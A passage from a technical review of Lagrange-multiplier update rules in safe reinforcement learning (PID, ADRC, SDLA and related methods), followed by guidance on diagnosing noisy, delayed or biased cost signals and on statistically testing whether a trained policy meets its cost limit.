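The proportional term makes λ noisier. In the earlier example with 20 episodes per update and α = 0.1, the cost estimate had a standard error of 8.9, and λ had a standard deviation of 2.9 under integral control alone. Adding K_P = 1 raises the standard deviation of λ to 8.9, while the true cost fluctuates about as much as before. Because λ cannot fall below zero, the noise also raises its average, which can penalise a policy that already satisfies the constraint. For a policy 2 units below the limit, with I = 0, λ should be zero but averages about 2.7.

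Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the proportional signal, giving weight 0.95 to the previous value and 0.05 to the new one. This lowers its standard error from 8.9 to 1.4 and the unwanted average penalty from 2.7 to about 0.05. But the smoothed signal is 19 updates old on average, so only about a quarter of the damping remains if cost oscillates with a period of 69 updates. About 90% remains if the period is 360 updates.

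Proportional control also helps when the cost data are delayed. With a delay of ten updates, the integral-only loop takes more than 2,000 updates to settle. Adding an unsmoothed proportional term with K_P = 1 cuts this to about 100, and cost dips 0.55 below the limit instead of 0.97. But the delay also lowers the largest stable K_P from about 19 to about 1.9, so a gain that works with fresh data can destabilise a delayed loop.

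#### The derivative term

The derivative term raises λ while cost is rising, even if it is below the limit. The term is zero when cost falls, so it never speeds up the removal of a penalty.

The derivative term is the most sensitive to noise because it subtracts two noisy estimates. In the same example, the difference between successive estimates has a standard deviation of 12.6, which would hide a true rise of 0.1 per update. Because the rule keeps only positive differences, noise adds an average of 5·K_D to λ even when the true cost is constant.

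Stooke and colleagues smooth the cost with a weight of 0.9 on the previous value, then compare values 15 updates apart. A rise of 0.1 per update then produces a difference of 1.5, against noise of 2.6, and the average false penalty falls to about 1·K_D. But the measured trend is about 16 updates old, so the derivative term can correct early only for slow changes.

#### The integral term

Once the loop settles, the proportional and derivative terms average zero, apart from the effects of the floors. The integral term I stops changing only when the cost signal equals d, so a constant bias shifts the true cost as much as it does under the ordinary update, regardless of the gains. The summed-update bound still holds with I in place of λ/α.

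Removing the integral term would not help, because with proportional control alone, λ is positive only while estimated cost exceeds the limit d. If the policy needs λ = 2 and K_P = 1, estimated cost has to stay 2 above d permanently.

### Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Safety Gym's robots. Each iteration collected about 13,000 steps, equivalent to 13 full episodes, and then updated λ once. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and ran each setting four times. The cost limits were 25 for a point robot seeking goals, 50 for a car pressing buttons, and 50 and 200 for a four-legged robot on two tasks.

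Cost overshot or oscillated on most tasks under integral control alone. On the four-legged robot's button task, adding proportional control with gain K_P = 1 to integral control with gain K_I = 0.01 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tried, from 50 to 200. On the same robot's goal task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 10⁻⁴, while reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 10⁻¹. On all four tasks, proportional control reduced the total excess cost over training for K_I below 10⁻¹, above which the integral term dominated.

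A large K_I also removed the oscillations. On the button task, integral control with K_I = 0.1 kept cost close to its limit, but it ended with lower reward than proportional-integral (PI) control with K_I = 0.001. During the first 500 iterations, the integral controller repeatedly swung the actor's objective between almost pure reward and almost pure cost. PI control held λ steadier, so the agent could learn from reward at every iteration. A flat cost curve alone therefore does not show that λ is well tuned.

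Adding the derivative term to either integral or PI control removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit five million steps into training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With derivative control, cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. The slower rise is useful where people need time to intervene, but the agent takes longer to use the higher limit.

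Because the optimal λ scales with the rewards, the gains have to scale with them too. To avoid this retuning, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to its own, so that λ = 1 gives the two gradients equal weight. Training on the point robot's task then looked nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. This rescaling makes gains easier to transfer, but it does not correct errors in the cost level.

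### Later comparisons with the ordinary update

Later studies disagree about how much PID control helps. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning of the PID version. Both were used with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an on-policy method that limits how far each update moves the policy. On a car navigation task, the two had the same average task score. PID lowered the mean episode cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th-percentile episode cost from 64 to 83.

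The strongest independent support for PID control comes from HASARD, a benchmark with first-person camera images, where Yu and colleagues compared several PPO variants. Across 18 combinations of task and difficulty, mean cost met the limit in nine with the PID multiplier and in three with the ordinary one. Mean cost exceeded the limit by at most 5% with the PID multiplier and by as much as 95% with the ordinary one. PID control also earned more reward in all 18 combinations. These results come from three archived runs per method and measure performance at the end of training.

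Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary update with PI control in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (first circulated as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). They trained PPO on eight tasks at two cost limits each, with ten runs per setting. They also trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 to see what trade-offs were possible.

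| Multiplier | Settings with mean cost within the limit | Largest mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the sweep | 9 of 16 | 106 |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 | 2.8 |
| PI control | 9 of 16 | 17.8 |

Neither update rule was consistently better, even on the same task. On a goal-seeking task with a cost limit of d = 10, the ordinary update ended at a mean cost of 9.1 and PI control at 27.5. On a pushing task with d = 25, the ordinary update ended at 25.4 and PI control at 20.4, and PI control also earned more reward. Spoor and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare methods at several cost limits. On some tasks, slightly tightening the limit reduces reward a lot in one range and little in another, so a comparison at a single limit can make either rule look better.

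However, this is a weak test of damping. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PI setting, K_P = K_I = 10⁻⁴. The integral gain was nominally 350 times smaller than the ordinary update's step size of 0.035, and the proportional gain was 2,500 to 10,000 times smaller than in the main experiments of Stooke and colleagues. At these gains, the proportional term adds only 0.01 to λ for an excess of 100, and the integral term would raise λ by about 3 over the full run of 1,750 updates for a steady excess of 17. The failure on the goal-seeking task may therefore show only that λ rose too slowly.

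The ordinary update also needs tuning. The OmniSafe documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial λ or learning rate can lower reward, while small values can lead to constraint violations. In a multi-agent comparison by Ji and colleagues, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended with a cost of 0.6 or less on six of eight speed-limited robots, but 59.7 on a swimmer.

### Estimating the disturbance: ADRC-Lagrangian

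Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) combines everything that pushes a system off course into one unknown disturbance, estimates it from the system's behaviour, and cancels it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, from January 2026, applies this to λ. It models the second time derivative of the policy's cost as an unknown disturbance f minus λ. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its update law stabilises cost only with a minus.

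An observer, a small auxiliary calculation, produces an estimate f̂ that follows f at a speed set by a gain ω. The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r. This target starts at the current cost and approaches d without oscillating, at a speed set by c_r:

r̈ = −2c_r·ṙ − c_r²·(r − d)

Dots denote rates of change over training. With e = Ĵ_C − r, the multiplier is:

λ = k₁e + k₂ė + f̂ − r̈

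Substituting the observer's equations gives:

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)·e + (k₂ + ω)·ė + ωk₁·∫e − r̈

This is a PID controller that follows r instead of d, with all three gains linked through ω. The paper presents PID as a special case of its method, but when ω is fixed and r = d, the method is also a special case of PID, because suitable PID gains can provide everything the observer does. The method adds to PID a moving target and a procedure for setting ω.

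The moving target prevents a large initial excess from building up a large integral, but it also tolerates some early violation. If c_r = 0.1 and cost is initially steady at 35 above the limit d, the target stays above d by more than 5% of that initial excess for about 47 updates. It allows a total excess of 700, or an average of 0.7 per update over a run of 1,000 updates. If cost starts below the limit, the target instead slows its initial rise.

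#### Choosing the observer gain

The paper derives a minimum ω that keeps the loop stable and the estimation error bounded. It depends on how strongly the disturbance can change with the cost (L₁) and with the cost's rate of change (L₂):

ω > max(ω̄, 0, (L₁ − k₁)/k₂, L₂ − k₂)

Here ω̄ is the largest real root of a fourth-degree polynomial whose coefficients depend on k₁, k₂ and the bounds on the disturbance. At every frequency, an observer with a gain above this minimum estimates the disturbance more accurately than an integral term does. At a somewhat higher gain, it also lags less than the integral term.

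These guarantees cover real changes in how cost evolves, but not errors in measuring it. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.1, raising ω from 1 to 10 raises the derivative gain from 1.1 to 10.1 and the integral gain from 0.1 to 1, so a faster observer makes the controller more sensitive to noise. During training, the method estimates L₁ and L₂ from the largest observed ratios of changes in the cost's acceleration to changes in its level or rate. Noise can inflate these ratios, especially when the change in level or rate is close to zero, and this raises ω. A constant bias also remains, because the observer receives only the reported cost and cannot distinguish a biased estimate from a real change.

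#### Experiments with ADRC

The paper tested the rule with PPO, TRPO and two off-policy methods, DDPG and TD3. The table shows the percentage of training in which cost exceeded the limit on two tasks, one where a car pushes a box and one where a racing car drives to goals.

| Algorithm | Push: ordinary | Push: PID | Push: ADRC | Race: ordinary | Race: PID | Race: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
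| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC reduced violations in every case, but barely did so for the off-policy methods on the racing task, where something other than the multiplier's dynamics probably kept costs high. On a swimming robot, ADRC also gave lower final costs than PID (16.8 versus 22.4 with PPO, and 19.0 versus 21.3 with TRPO).

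The ablation suggests that the moving target matters at least as much as the observer. With PPO on the racing task, the complete method violated the limit 33% of the time. Removing the adaptive observer gain raised this to 54%, and removing the moving target raised it to 65%. The PID baseline violated the limit 79% of the time.

ADRC still needs tuning. On the same task, violations rose from 20% to 33% to 70% as k₁ increased from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1. A faster target also increased violations, from 33% at c_r = 0.1 to 63% at c_r = 0.25. All these settings beat the PID baseline, but their results vary too much to rely on defaults.

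### A smooth response instead of a running sum: SDLA

If the policy is fixed, the exact solution for λ jumps from zero to its cap as cost crosses the limit. Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, replaces this jump with a continuous response. For each batch of episodes, it chooses the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises:

g(λ) = τ·log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2β)

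R and C are an episode's total discounted reward and cost, and J_C is their average cost, so d has to be in the same units. The parameter τ controls how strongly the first term favours the best episodes, and β controls how strongly λ responds. Between its two limits, the solution satisfies:

λ = β(J_C + m(λ) − d)

Here m(λ) is the average cost of the episodes, weighted by e^((R − λC)/τ), so episodes with high reward and low cost count most. A ternary search finds the solution by repeatedly discarding a third of the interval. With a cap of 10, the interval is about 0.02 wide after 15 rounds. The search requires no dual step size.

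If every episode has the same cost, m equals J_C and the formula becomes λ = β(2J_C − d). With a limit of d = 25 and the default β = 0.1, λ is 0 when the cost is 12.5, 1.5 when it is 20, and 2.5 when it is 25. The penalty therefore starts once the cost exceeds half the limit.

#### How variable costs weaken the response

When episode costs vary, a larger λ shifts weight towards cheap episodes, which lowers m(λ) and limits the rise in λ. If both the old and new values lie between the limits, the change is:

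change in λ = D / (1/β + V)

D is the change in J_C plus the change in the weighted cost at the old λ. V is the weighted variance of episode costs divided by τ, averaged over the values of λ between the old one and the new one. With β = 0.1, λ moves by 0.1 per unit of D when V = 0, but only by 0.025 when V = 30.

For example, if two episodes have rewards of 3 and 2 and costs of 40 and 10, their mean cost is 25, which equals the limit. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the solution is λ = 1.0, compared with 2.5 if both episodes had cost 25.

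The damping is strongest when costs vary most, which is often when the estimate is noisiest. But V measures the spread between episodes, so unlike the uncertainty in their average, it does not shrink as the batch grows. A small τ can also make m(λ) depend on very few episodes. At τ = 1, an episode whose reward minus λ times cost is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight.

#### No exact enforcement of the limit

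SDLA has no running sum, so the bound on summed updates does not apply to it. The true cost settles at the limit only if β has the right value for the optimal λ. In the two-variable model with a = c = 1 and equal episode costs, the true cost settles at 23.75 if the optimal λ is 1 and at 26.25 if it is 4. Yu and colleagues prove that the right β gives the exact constrained optimum, but calculating that β requires knowing the optimal λ.

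The same property makes SDLA less sensitive to bias. In this model, underestimating every cost by 5 raises the true cost by only 0.8, compared with 5 under an integral rule.

Yu and colleagues bound the violation at rest for exact costs. Suppose some policy stays σ below the limit and gives up at most Δ in reward compared with the best unconstrained policy. If λ_max is at least Δ/σ, the violation is at most:

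(√(σ² + 4Δ/β) − σ)/2

With σ = 10, Δ = 100 and β = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 27. The bound applies to small problems where the policy is a table of action probabilities and randomness in the policy is rewarded.

#### The bound under delay and errors

In the same setting, Yu and colleagues prove that the loop converges when λ is one policy iteration out of date. Let n be the number of actor updates between changes in λ, ξ the largest error in the actor's value estimates, and ζ the largest error in the calculated λ. In the long run, the distance between the policy and its resting point is at most:

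E = (A₀χ^(n−1) + A₁ξ + hζ) / (1 − hL)

λ is then at most ζ + L·E from its own resting point. A₀ and A₁ are constants, and χ is a number below 1 that measures how quickly the actor learns. h measures how much the best policy moves per unit of λ, and L how much λ moves per unit of policy change. The bound requires hL < 1, meaning that a change must shrink as it passes once around the loop. At hL = 0.5 the denominator doubles the errors, and at 0.9 it multiplies them by ten.

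Each term corresponds to a separate fault. More actor updates reduce the first, better critics the second, and more accurate episode costs the third. Because ζ is a maximum, the bound does not shrink when errors average out. L also grows with β, so a smaller β helps stability but loosens the bound on constraint violation.

#### Experiments with SDLA

On HASARD, PPO with SDLA was the only method whose mean cost met the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. On one task with a limit of 50, it earned a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8. Better control of λ near the limit cannot fully explain this result, because SDLA's cost was far below the limit. The baselines were archived runs, so differences in training may have contributed.

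The training logs from the speed-limited robots are more direct evidence. Compared with the ordinary multiplier, SDLA cut the share of updates above the limit from 38.7% to 6.7% on the ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% on Walker2d, even though λ moved about ten times as far per update. A multiplier can therefore move quickly without destabilising training, provided it moves at the right time.

Part of the improvement comes from starting the penalty early. Yu and colleagues tested a version that starts the penalty only when the weighted cost exceeds d. On the ant, its final cost averaged 51.4 against a limit of 25, though the runs varied widely. A version that starts the penalty at d/2 averaged 25.5 and violated the limit in 24.8% of updates. The complete method averaged 19.7 and violated it in 6.7%, so its use of the current mean cost also helped.

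### Averaged integrals and diffusion policies

A long violation can make the integral so large that λ stays too high well after cost has fallen. Control engineers call this windup, and they typically prevent it by capping the integral or by not adding to it while the controller is at its limit. The floor at I = 0 prevents the opposite problem, in which a long safe period delays the response to a new violation.

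Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replace the running sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(Δ − I)

This prevents windup, but the loop no longer enforces the limit exactly. Once the loop settles, I equals Δ, so λ = (K_P + K_I)·Δ. If the policy needs λ = 2 and the two gains add to 1, estimated cost stays 2 above the limit, as with proportional control. The printed algorithm differs from this equation in that it applies a floor at zero to the difference Δ − I, so I could never fall.

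In a test on a car navigation task with d = 25, the averaged version met the constraint with good reward, while ordinary PID often violated it and had erratic reward. The agent in this test updates λ from a deliberately conservative cost critic, which may have hidden the remaining excess. Capping an ordinary integral well above the needed λ is a safer way to limit windup.

Changing the actor's objective can also damp λ. Cheng and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian with a diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The objective guides every step, so errors in λ can distort the whole range of actions. In their comparisons, λ was unstable with the standard Lagrangian. With the augmented one, λ settled at zero and cost came within its threshold sooner.

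Even when the multiplier is zero, the quadratic term still penalises each action whose predicted cost exceeds the threshold. This can be stricter than a limit on average cost. In the two-armed bandit with a limit of 0.3, a penalty coefficient above about 4.1 rules out the costly arm even at λ = 0, although the best policy pulls it 30% of the time. Cheng and colleagues average several cost critics to improve accuracy, but averaging doesn't remove any error that the critics share.

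### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves | What needs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | Zero-mean noise, if α is small | Oscillation, delay, all of a constant bias | α, initial λ |
| PI control | Oscillation, some effects of delay | Noise passed directly to λ, all of a constant bias | K_P, K_I, smoothing |
| PID control | Also overshoot from steadily rising cost | Amplified noise, all of a constant bias | Also K_D and the interval between compared costs |
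| ADRC | Early overshoot, slow changes in cost | Noise at high ω, all of a constant bias | k₁, k₂, c_r, and a check on the automatic ω |
| SDLA | Jumps and late responses, part of a constant bias | An offset from d even with exact costs, noise from heavily weighted episodes | β, τ, λ_max |
| Weighted-average integral | Windup, part of a constant bias | A lasting excess even with exact costs | K_P, K_I, K_D, w |
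| Augmented Lagrangian | Oscillation, large excesses | Critic errors in the penalty, bias in the signal for λ | ρ, α |

If measured cost drives λ and the curves oscillate, PI control is a sensible first change because it damps the oscillation without moving the equilibrium. K_P should be large enough for a typical excess to change λ noticeably, and the smoothing lag should be short compared with the oscillation period. A derivative term is worth adding only if cost still overshoots and its trend is distinguishable from the noise. SDLA makes more sense when avoiding violations during training matters more than using the full cost allowance, but its final cost needs checking because the rule doesn't drive it exactly to d.

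## Finding the cause in a training run and testing the final policy

A rule that damps oscillation does not correct a biased cost estimate, so it is worth identifying the fault before changing the loop. The usual plot of λ and the cost estimate is not enough to identify it, because the dual update keeps the average estimate near d whatever the true cost is.

### What to log

At every dual update, the training loop should record λ, the signal used to update it, whether λ hit its floor or cap, and the cost critic's predictions for the first states of recent episodes. At regular intervals, it should also save the policy and run separate evaluation episodes that are not used to update the critics or λ. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates expected cost this way throughout training.

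During evaluation, the policy has to choose actions the same way it will when deployed. In the two-armed bandit, a policy that pulls the costly arm 40% of the time has a cost of 0.4, but an evaluation that always takes the more likely arm gives a cost of 0.

Checking the multiplier update against the training log requires no extra episodes. While λ stays strictly between its floor and its cap, its total change should equal α times the sum of the differences between the signal and d. If the logged change is different, the code is applying a different update, such as one that rescales the step with Adam or compares costs in discounted units.

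### The tests in order

The first thing to check is bias in the cost signal, because it determines whether a settled run can meet the limit. The check compares the average signal with the average evaluated cost across several policies saved late in training, spread over a whole cycle if cost oscillates. If episode costs have a standard deviation of σ = 40, 1,600 evaluation episodes give a standard error of 1, which is enough to detect a gap of about 2. The critic has to be checked separately by comparing its estimates with discounted costs from the same states, as Gao and colleagues did.

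If a critic trains only the actor, its errors matter mainly when they change the ranking of actions. With a simulator that can restore a saved state, one can test this by taking each of two actions from that state, following the policy afterwards, and comparing the measured difference in cost with the predicted one. If the discounted costs have a standard deviation of 10, 200 runs per action give the measured difference a standard error of 1.

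Researchers can measure the noise by freezing the policy and the critics and computing the signal about 30 times from fresh data. The standard deviation of these estimates measures the noise alone, with a standard error of about 13%. If it is 8, and the signal's standard deviation during training is 10, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of √(100 − 64) = 6.

How often the logged cost crosses the limit gives a quicker hint. In Yu and colleagues' logs of the ordinary multiplier on the ant, cost was above the limit in 38.7% of updates. If successive values were independent, 47% of consecutive pairs would fall on opposite sides of the limit, but only 5.2% did. At two crossings per cycle, that suggests cycles of about 38 updates. Slow swings in cost would explain the low crossing rate, but so would a logged cost that is itself a running average.

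The most direct way to measure delay is to store the policy version with every transition and average the age of the data behind each signal. This average doesn't include any lag in a critic, so it also helps to shift the signal against evaluated cost and find the lag with the highest correlation. The delay can also be calculated from λ, which lags evaluated cost by a quarter of a cycle plus the delay. With a period of 76 updates and a lag of 29, the delay is 29 − 19 = 10 updates. Correlating λ with the logged signal doesn't reveal the delay, because λ always lags that signal by a quarter of a cycle. Correlation with evaluated cost can only resolve the delay if the evaluations are closer together than the delay itself.

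A final test is to hold λ at its recent average and keep training the actor. If the oscillations fade, the feedback loop through λ was sustaining them. If they continue, their source is the actor, a critic or the environment. Cost may drift away from the limit d while λ is fixed, but this doesn't affect the test.

A gentler test is to divide α by four. The loop's natural frequency is proportional to √α, so oscillations caused by the loop should take about twice as long or die out, while a cycle in the environment keeps its period. The test should start from a policy whose cost is near the limit, because a small α prolongs any violation.

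Both versions also stop oscillations that noise keeps restarting in a stable loop, so they can't distinguish these from a self-sustaining cycle. Restoring λ's normal updates and collecting four times as many episodes for each update can tell the two apart. Oscillations driven by noise should halve, while a self-sustaining cycle should stay roughly the same size.

### Signatures and look-alikes

| Cause | What the curves look like | Confirming test | First remedy |
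|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The signal jumps between updates and often crosses d; λ wanders | With the policy frozen, the signal varies almost as much as in training | Smaller α, or more episodes per update |
| Delay | Smooth waves; λ is still rising when evaluated cost is well below d | The signal trails evaluated cost and keeps drifting after the policy is frozen | Fresher data, then smaller α |
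| Bias in the dual signal | λ settles and the signal averages d, but evaluated cost does not | Signal and evaluation differ on the same saved policies | Update λ from measured cost |
| Bias in the actor's critic | λ is high or rising, and both the signal and evaluated cost stay above d | Measured differences between actions contradict the predicted ones | Correct the handling of time limits, then try a conservative critic |
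| Oscillation with exact costs | Regular waves; λ trails evaluated cost by a quarter of a cycle | The waves stop when λ is fixed and keep their size with larger batches | PI control or an augmented Lagrangian |
| Infeasible limit | λ climbs or stays at its cap; cost levels off above d and reward falls | No policy found has an evaluated cost below d, even without regard to reward | Raise d or change the task |

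A steadily climbing λ has at least four possible causes. If evaluated cost is already below d, the cost estimate used to update λ is too high. If evaluated cost is above d but still falling, λ may be adapting too slowly. Fixing λ at a higher value tests this, and doing so brought cost within the limit in Shmueli and Shperberg's HalfCheetah runs. A few fixed values are enough for a diagnosis, whereas Spoor and colleagues' full study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

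If evaluated cost has stopped falling, either the limit is infeasible or the critic misranks actions. One policy with an evaluated cost below d proves that the limit is feasible, even if the policy earns no reward, so a robot that stands still may be enough. Failing to find such a policy by training on cost alone is weaker evidence that the limit is infeasible, because a critic that misranks actions would misdirect that training too.

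If the limit is feasible, Li and colleagues' frozen-critic experiment can be extended to test the critic's ranking of actions by running real episodes with the actors trained at each value of λ. If predicted cost falls as λ rises but measured cost does not, the critic is steering the actor towards actions whose cost it underestimates.

### An illustrative run

In an invented example, an off-policy agent has a cost limit of d = 25 and α = 0.01. It updates λ using the critic's prediction, converted to episode cost and averaged over the latest 21 updates. Late in training, this signal swings between 17 and 33 with a period of 80 updates and averages 25.0, while λ swings between 0.5 and 2.5. Judging by the log, the run oscillates but meets its limit on average. However, the final policy has an evaluated cost of 38.

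The team evaluates eight saved policies, ten updates apart, for 250 episodes each. The average cost is 31.0, with a standard error of 0.9 (σ = 40), so the signal is about 6 too low. Evaluated cost swings between roughly 22 and 40. The final policy's excess of 13 therefore comes from bias (6) and from stopping at a bad point in the cycle (7).

Next, the team freezes the policy and recomputes the signal 30 times. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 5.7 in training, so noise accounts for only about 3% of the variance. The signal lags evaluated cost by about ten updates, which is the mean lag of a 21-update moving average. When the team fixes λ at 1.5, the oscillations fade within about 40 updates. The run has a biased signal and a delayed loop, and a larger batch would not have fixed either problem.

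Updating λ from measured cost removes the bias, and dropping the 21-update average removes the delay. In the two-variable model, oscillations with this period would then shrink by more than 90% in each cycle. However, the cost estimates would be noisier, with a standard error of 8.9 from 20 episodes per update. At α = 0.01, this noise would make the true cost fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 2. The team lowers α to 0.0025, which halves this standard deviation.

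### Acceptance testing

The repaired loop holds true cost at about 25, which is the constraint's limit. A policy exactly at the limit passes a test with a 95% confidence bound only 5% of the time. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same problem for limits on probabilities, where a policy at the threshold leaves no margin that a finite sample could detect. The training limit therefore has to be somewhat stricter than the acceptance limit.

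The test itself is simple. Freeze the policy, choose the number of episodes n in advance, run n fresh episodes, and calculate their mean cost and standard deviation s. Accept the policy if

mean + 1.645 · s/√n ≤ d

The 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. For a policy whose true cost is a margin m below the limit, the sample size needed is about

n = ((1.645 + z) · σ/m)²

where z = 0 gives an even chance of passing and z = 1.28 gives a 90% chance. With σ = 40:

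| True margin below the limit | Episodes for a 50% chance of passing | Episodes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,300 | 13,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 170 | 550 |

At 1,000 steps per episode, 3,400 episodes take 3.4 million steps, more than the one to three million that Li and colleagues used to train each off-policy agent. A wider margin reduces the number of test episodes needed but also lowers reward. In the invented run, the team lowers the training limit to 22, which reduces reward by about 6 units if λ settles near 2. A test of 2,000 episodes then gives a mean of 22.4 and a bound of 23.9, so the policy passes.

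#### Rare, very costly episodes

The simple bound assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal, which fails when a few episodes account for most of the cost. Suppose 3% of episodes cost 1,000, because the robot gets stuck in a hazard, and the rest cost nothing. The true mean cost is 30, but a test of 50 episodes has a 22% chance of containing no costly episode. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the policy passes.

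Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, used a bound without this weakness, the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil. If M is the largest possible episode cost and p is the accepted chance of error, the bound is:

mean + s·√(2·ln(2/p)/n) + 7M·ln(2/p)/(3(n − 1))

With M = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the last term alone is 71 at n = 100, so no policy could pass a limit of 25. At n = 2,000, the last term is 3.5, and with s = 40 the total margin above the mean is 5.7, compared with 1.1 for the normal approximation.

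Haroon and Fleming applied this bound to policies trained by imitating filtered offline data, using 2,000 fresh episodes for each of five training seeds on 15 tasks. On ten tasks, the bound was within the cost limit for all five seeds. On one of the others, a car navigation task, every seed's mean cost was within the limit but the bound exceeded it by 1.1. Judged by mean cost alone, all 15 tasks had the same result with 100 episodes as with 2,000, so 100 episodes were enough to estimate which tasks met their limits, but far too few to prove it with this bound.

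A limit on the share of bad episodes is a different requirement from a limit on mean cost, and testing it can take fewer episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure establish a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. As with mean cost, the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit.

#### Fresh episodes and repeated tests

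Episodes used to choose the policy can't also be used to certify it. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true cost and each gets 50 evaluation episodes. If the standard deviation of episode cost is σ = 40, the lowest of the ten sample means is, on average, 8.7 below the true cost. The same selection effect biases cost critics. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes removes this bias from its cost estimate.

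Testing several policies also raises the chance that a bad one passes. If ten policies all sit exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test is 40%. Using a 99.5% bound for each policy keeps the overall chance below 5%, but requires about 2.5 times as many episodes for the same precision. For limits on the rate of violations, *ActiveEvidence* (2026) fixes the policies, the target and the confidence level before opening the test episodes, adjusts each bound for the number of policies, and includes the failures in its results table. It rejected one of its three policies, which had 31 violations in 500 episodes, because the upper bound of 8.2% exceeded the target.

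*CORE-RL* suggests starting with a small sample of episodes and adding more only while the policy still looks able to pass. This saves episodes, but each extra check gives the policy another chance to pass by luck. A test with two checks can allow for this by using a 97.5% confidence bound at each.

### What averages hide

A signed average over training lets cautious episodes offset violations, so *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) also defines a stricter measure that counts only the excess over the cost limit. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues consider this offsetting unsafe in practice. Their algorithm keeps the total excess over K episodes roughly proportional to √K.

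Violating the constraint can also inflate the reported reward. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows, for repeated one-step decisions, that a policy can earn more than the best policy within the limit only by exceeding the limit, and that the extra reward is at most the optimal λ times the excess. If the optimal λ is 0.5, a checkpoint that is 10 over the limit can earn up to 5 units more than the best policy that meets it. Reporting the best reward from training therefore favours checkpoints that broke the constraint.

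The mean cost over seeds can meet the limit when some policies exceed it, and can exceed the limit when most policies meet it. Li and colleagues ran two methods with stricter, state-by-state constraints as baselines on HalfCheetah, where the limit was 10. RESPO had a mean cost of 9.8, but only two of its five runs met the limit. RCRL had a mean cost of 195, although four of its five runs met the limit. On one of Haroon and Fleming's tasks, the mean was 21 against a limit of 25, but two of the five policies cost 59.1 and 27.6. Statistics of the training data were too weakly related to cost to identify in advance which seeds would exceed the limit, so each policy needs to be tested separately.

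Smoothing a learning curve hides oscillation. Li and colleagues plot a moving average over 10% of the training steps, which would flatten most shorter cycles, though their tables use the raw values. Their peak cost can also understate the peaks in individual runs, because they average the five runs at each checkpoint and then take the highest average. If each run reached a cost of 100 once, at a different checkpoint, and stayed at 10 otherwise, the reported peak would be only 28.

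Even a correct mean does not measure how high costs get in the worst episodes. In Haroon and Fleming's evaluations, policies that imitated only safe episodes still exceeded the limit in about a quarter of episodes. To capture such episodes, *Saute RL* reports percentiles as well as the mean. With the PID multiplier on the car navigation task, a tenth of episodes had a cost of about 48 or more, which is three and a half times the mean.

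A paper that uses a Lagrange multiplier should report at least the following:

- the evaluated cost of every seed at a checkpoint fixed in advance, with the number of episodes, an upper confidence bound, and the number of seeds within the limit;
- the share of training updates above the limit and the average excess, both from unsmoothed logs;
- each seed's peak cost, and the 90th and 99th percentiles of episode cost;
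- the share of updates with λ at its floor or near its cap;
- the source, units and age of the dual signal, the episodes per update, α, and the optimiser.

The average excess needs a clear definition because its value depends on which updates are included. Yu and colleagues average over all updates, including those below the limit, and get 3.25 for the ordinary multiplier on the ant. Averaging over only the updates above the limit gives about 8.4.
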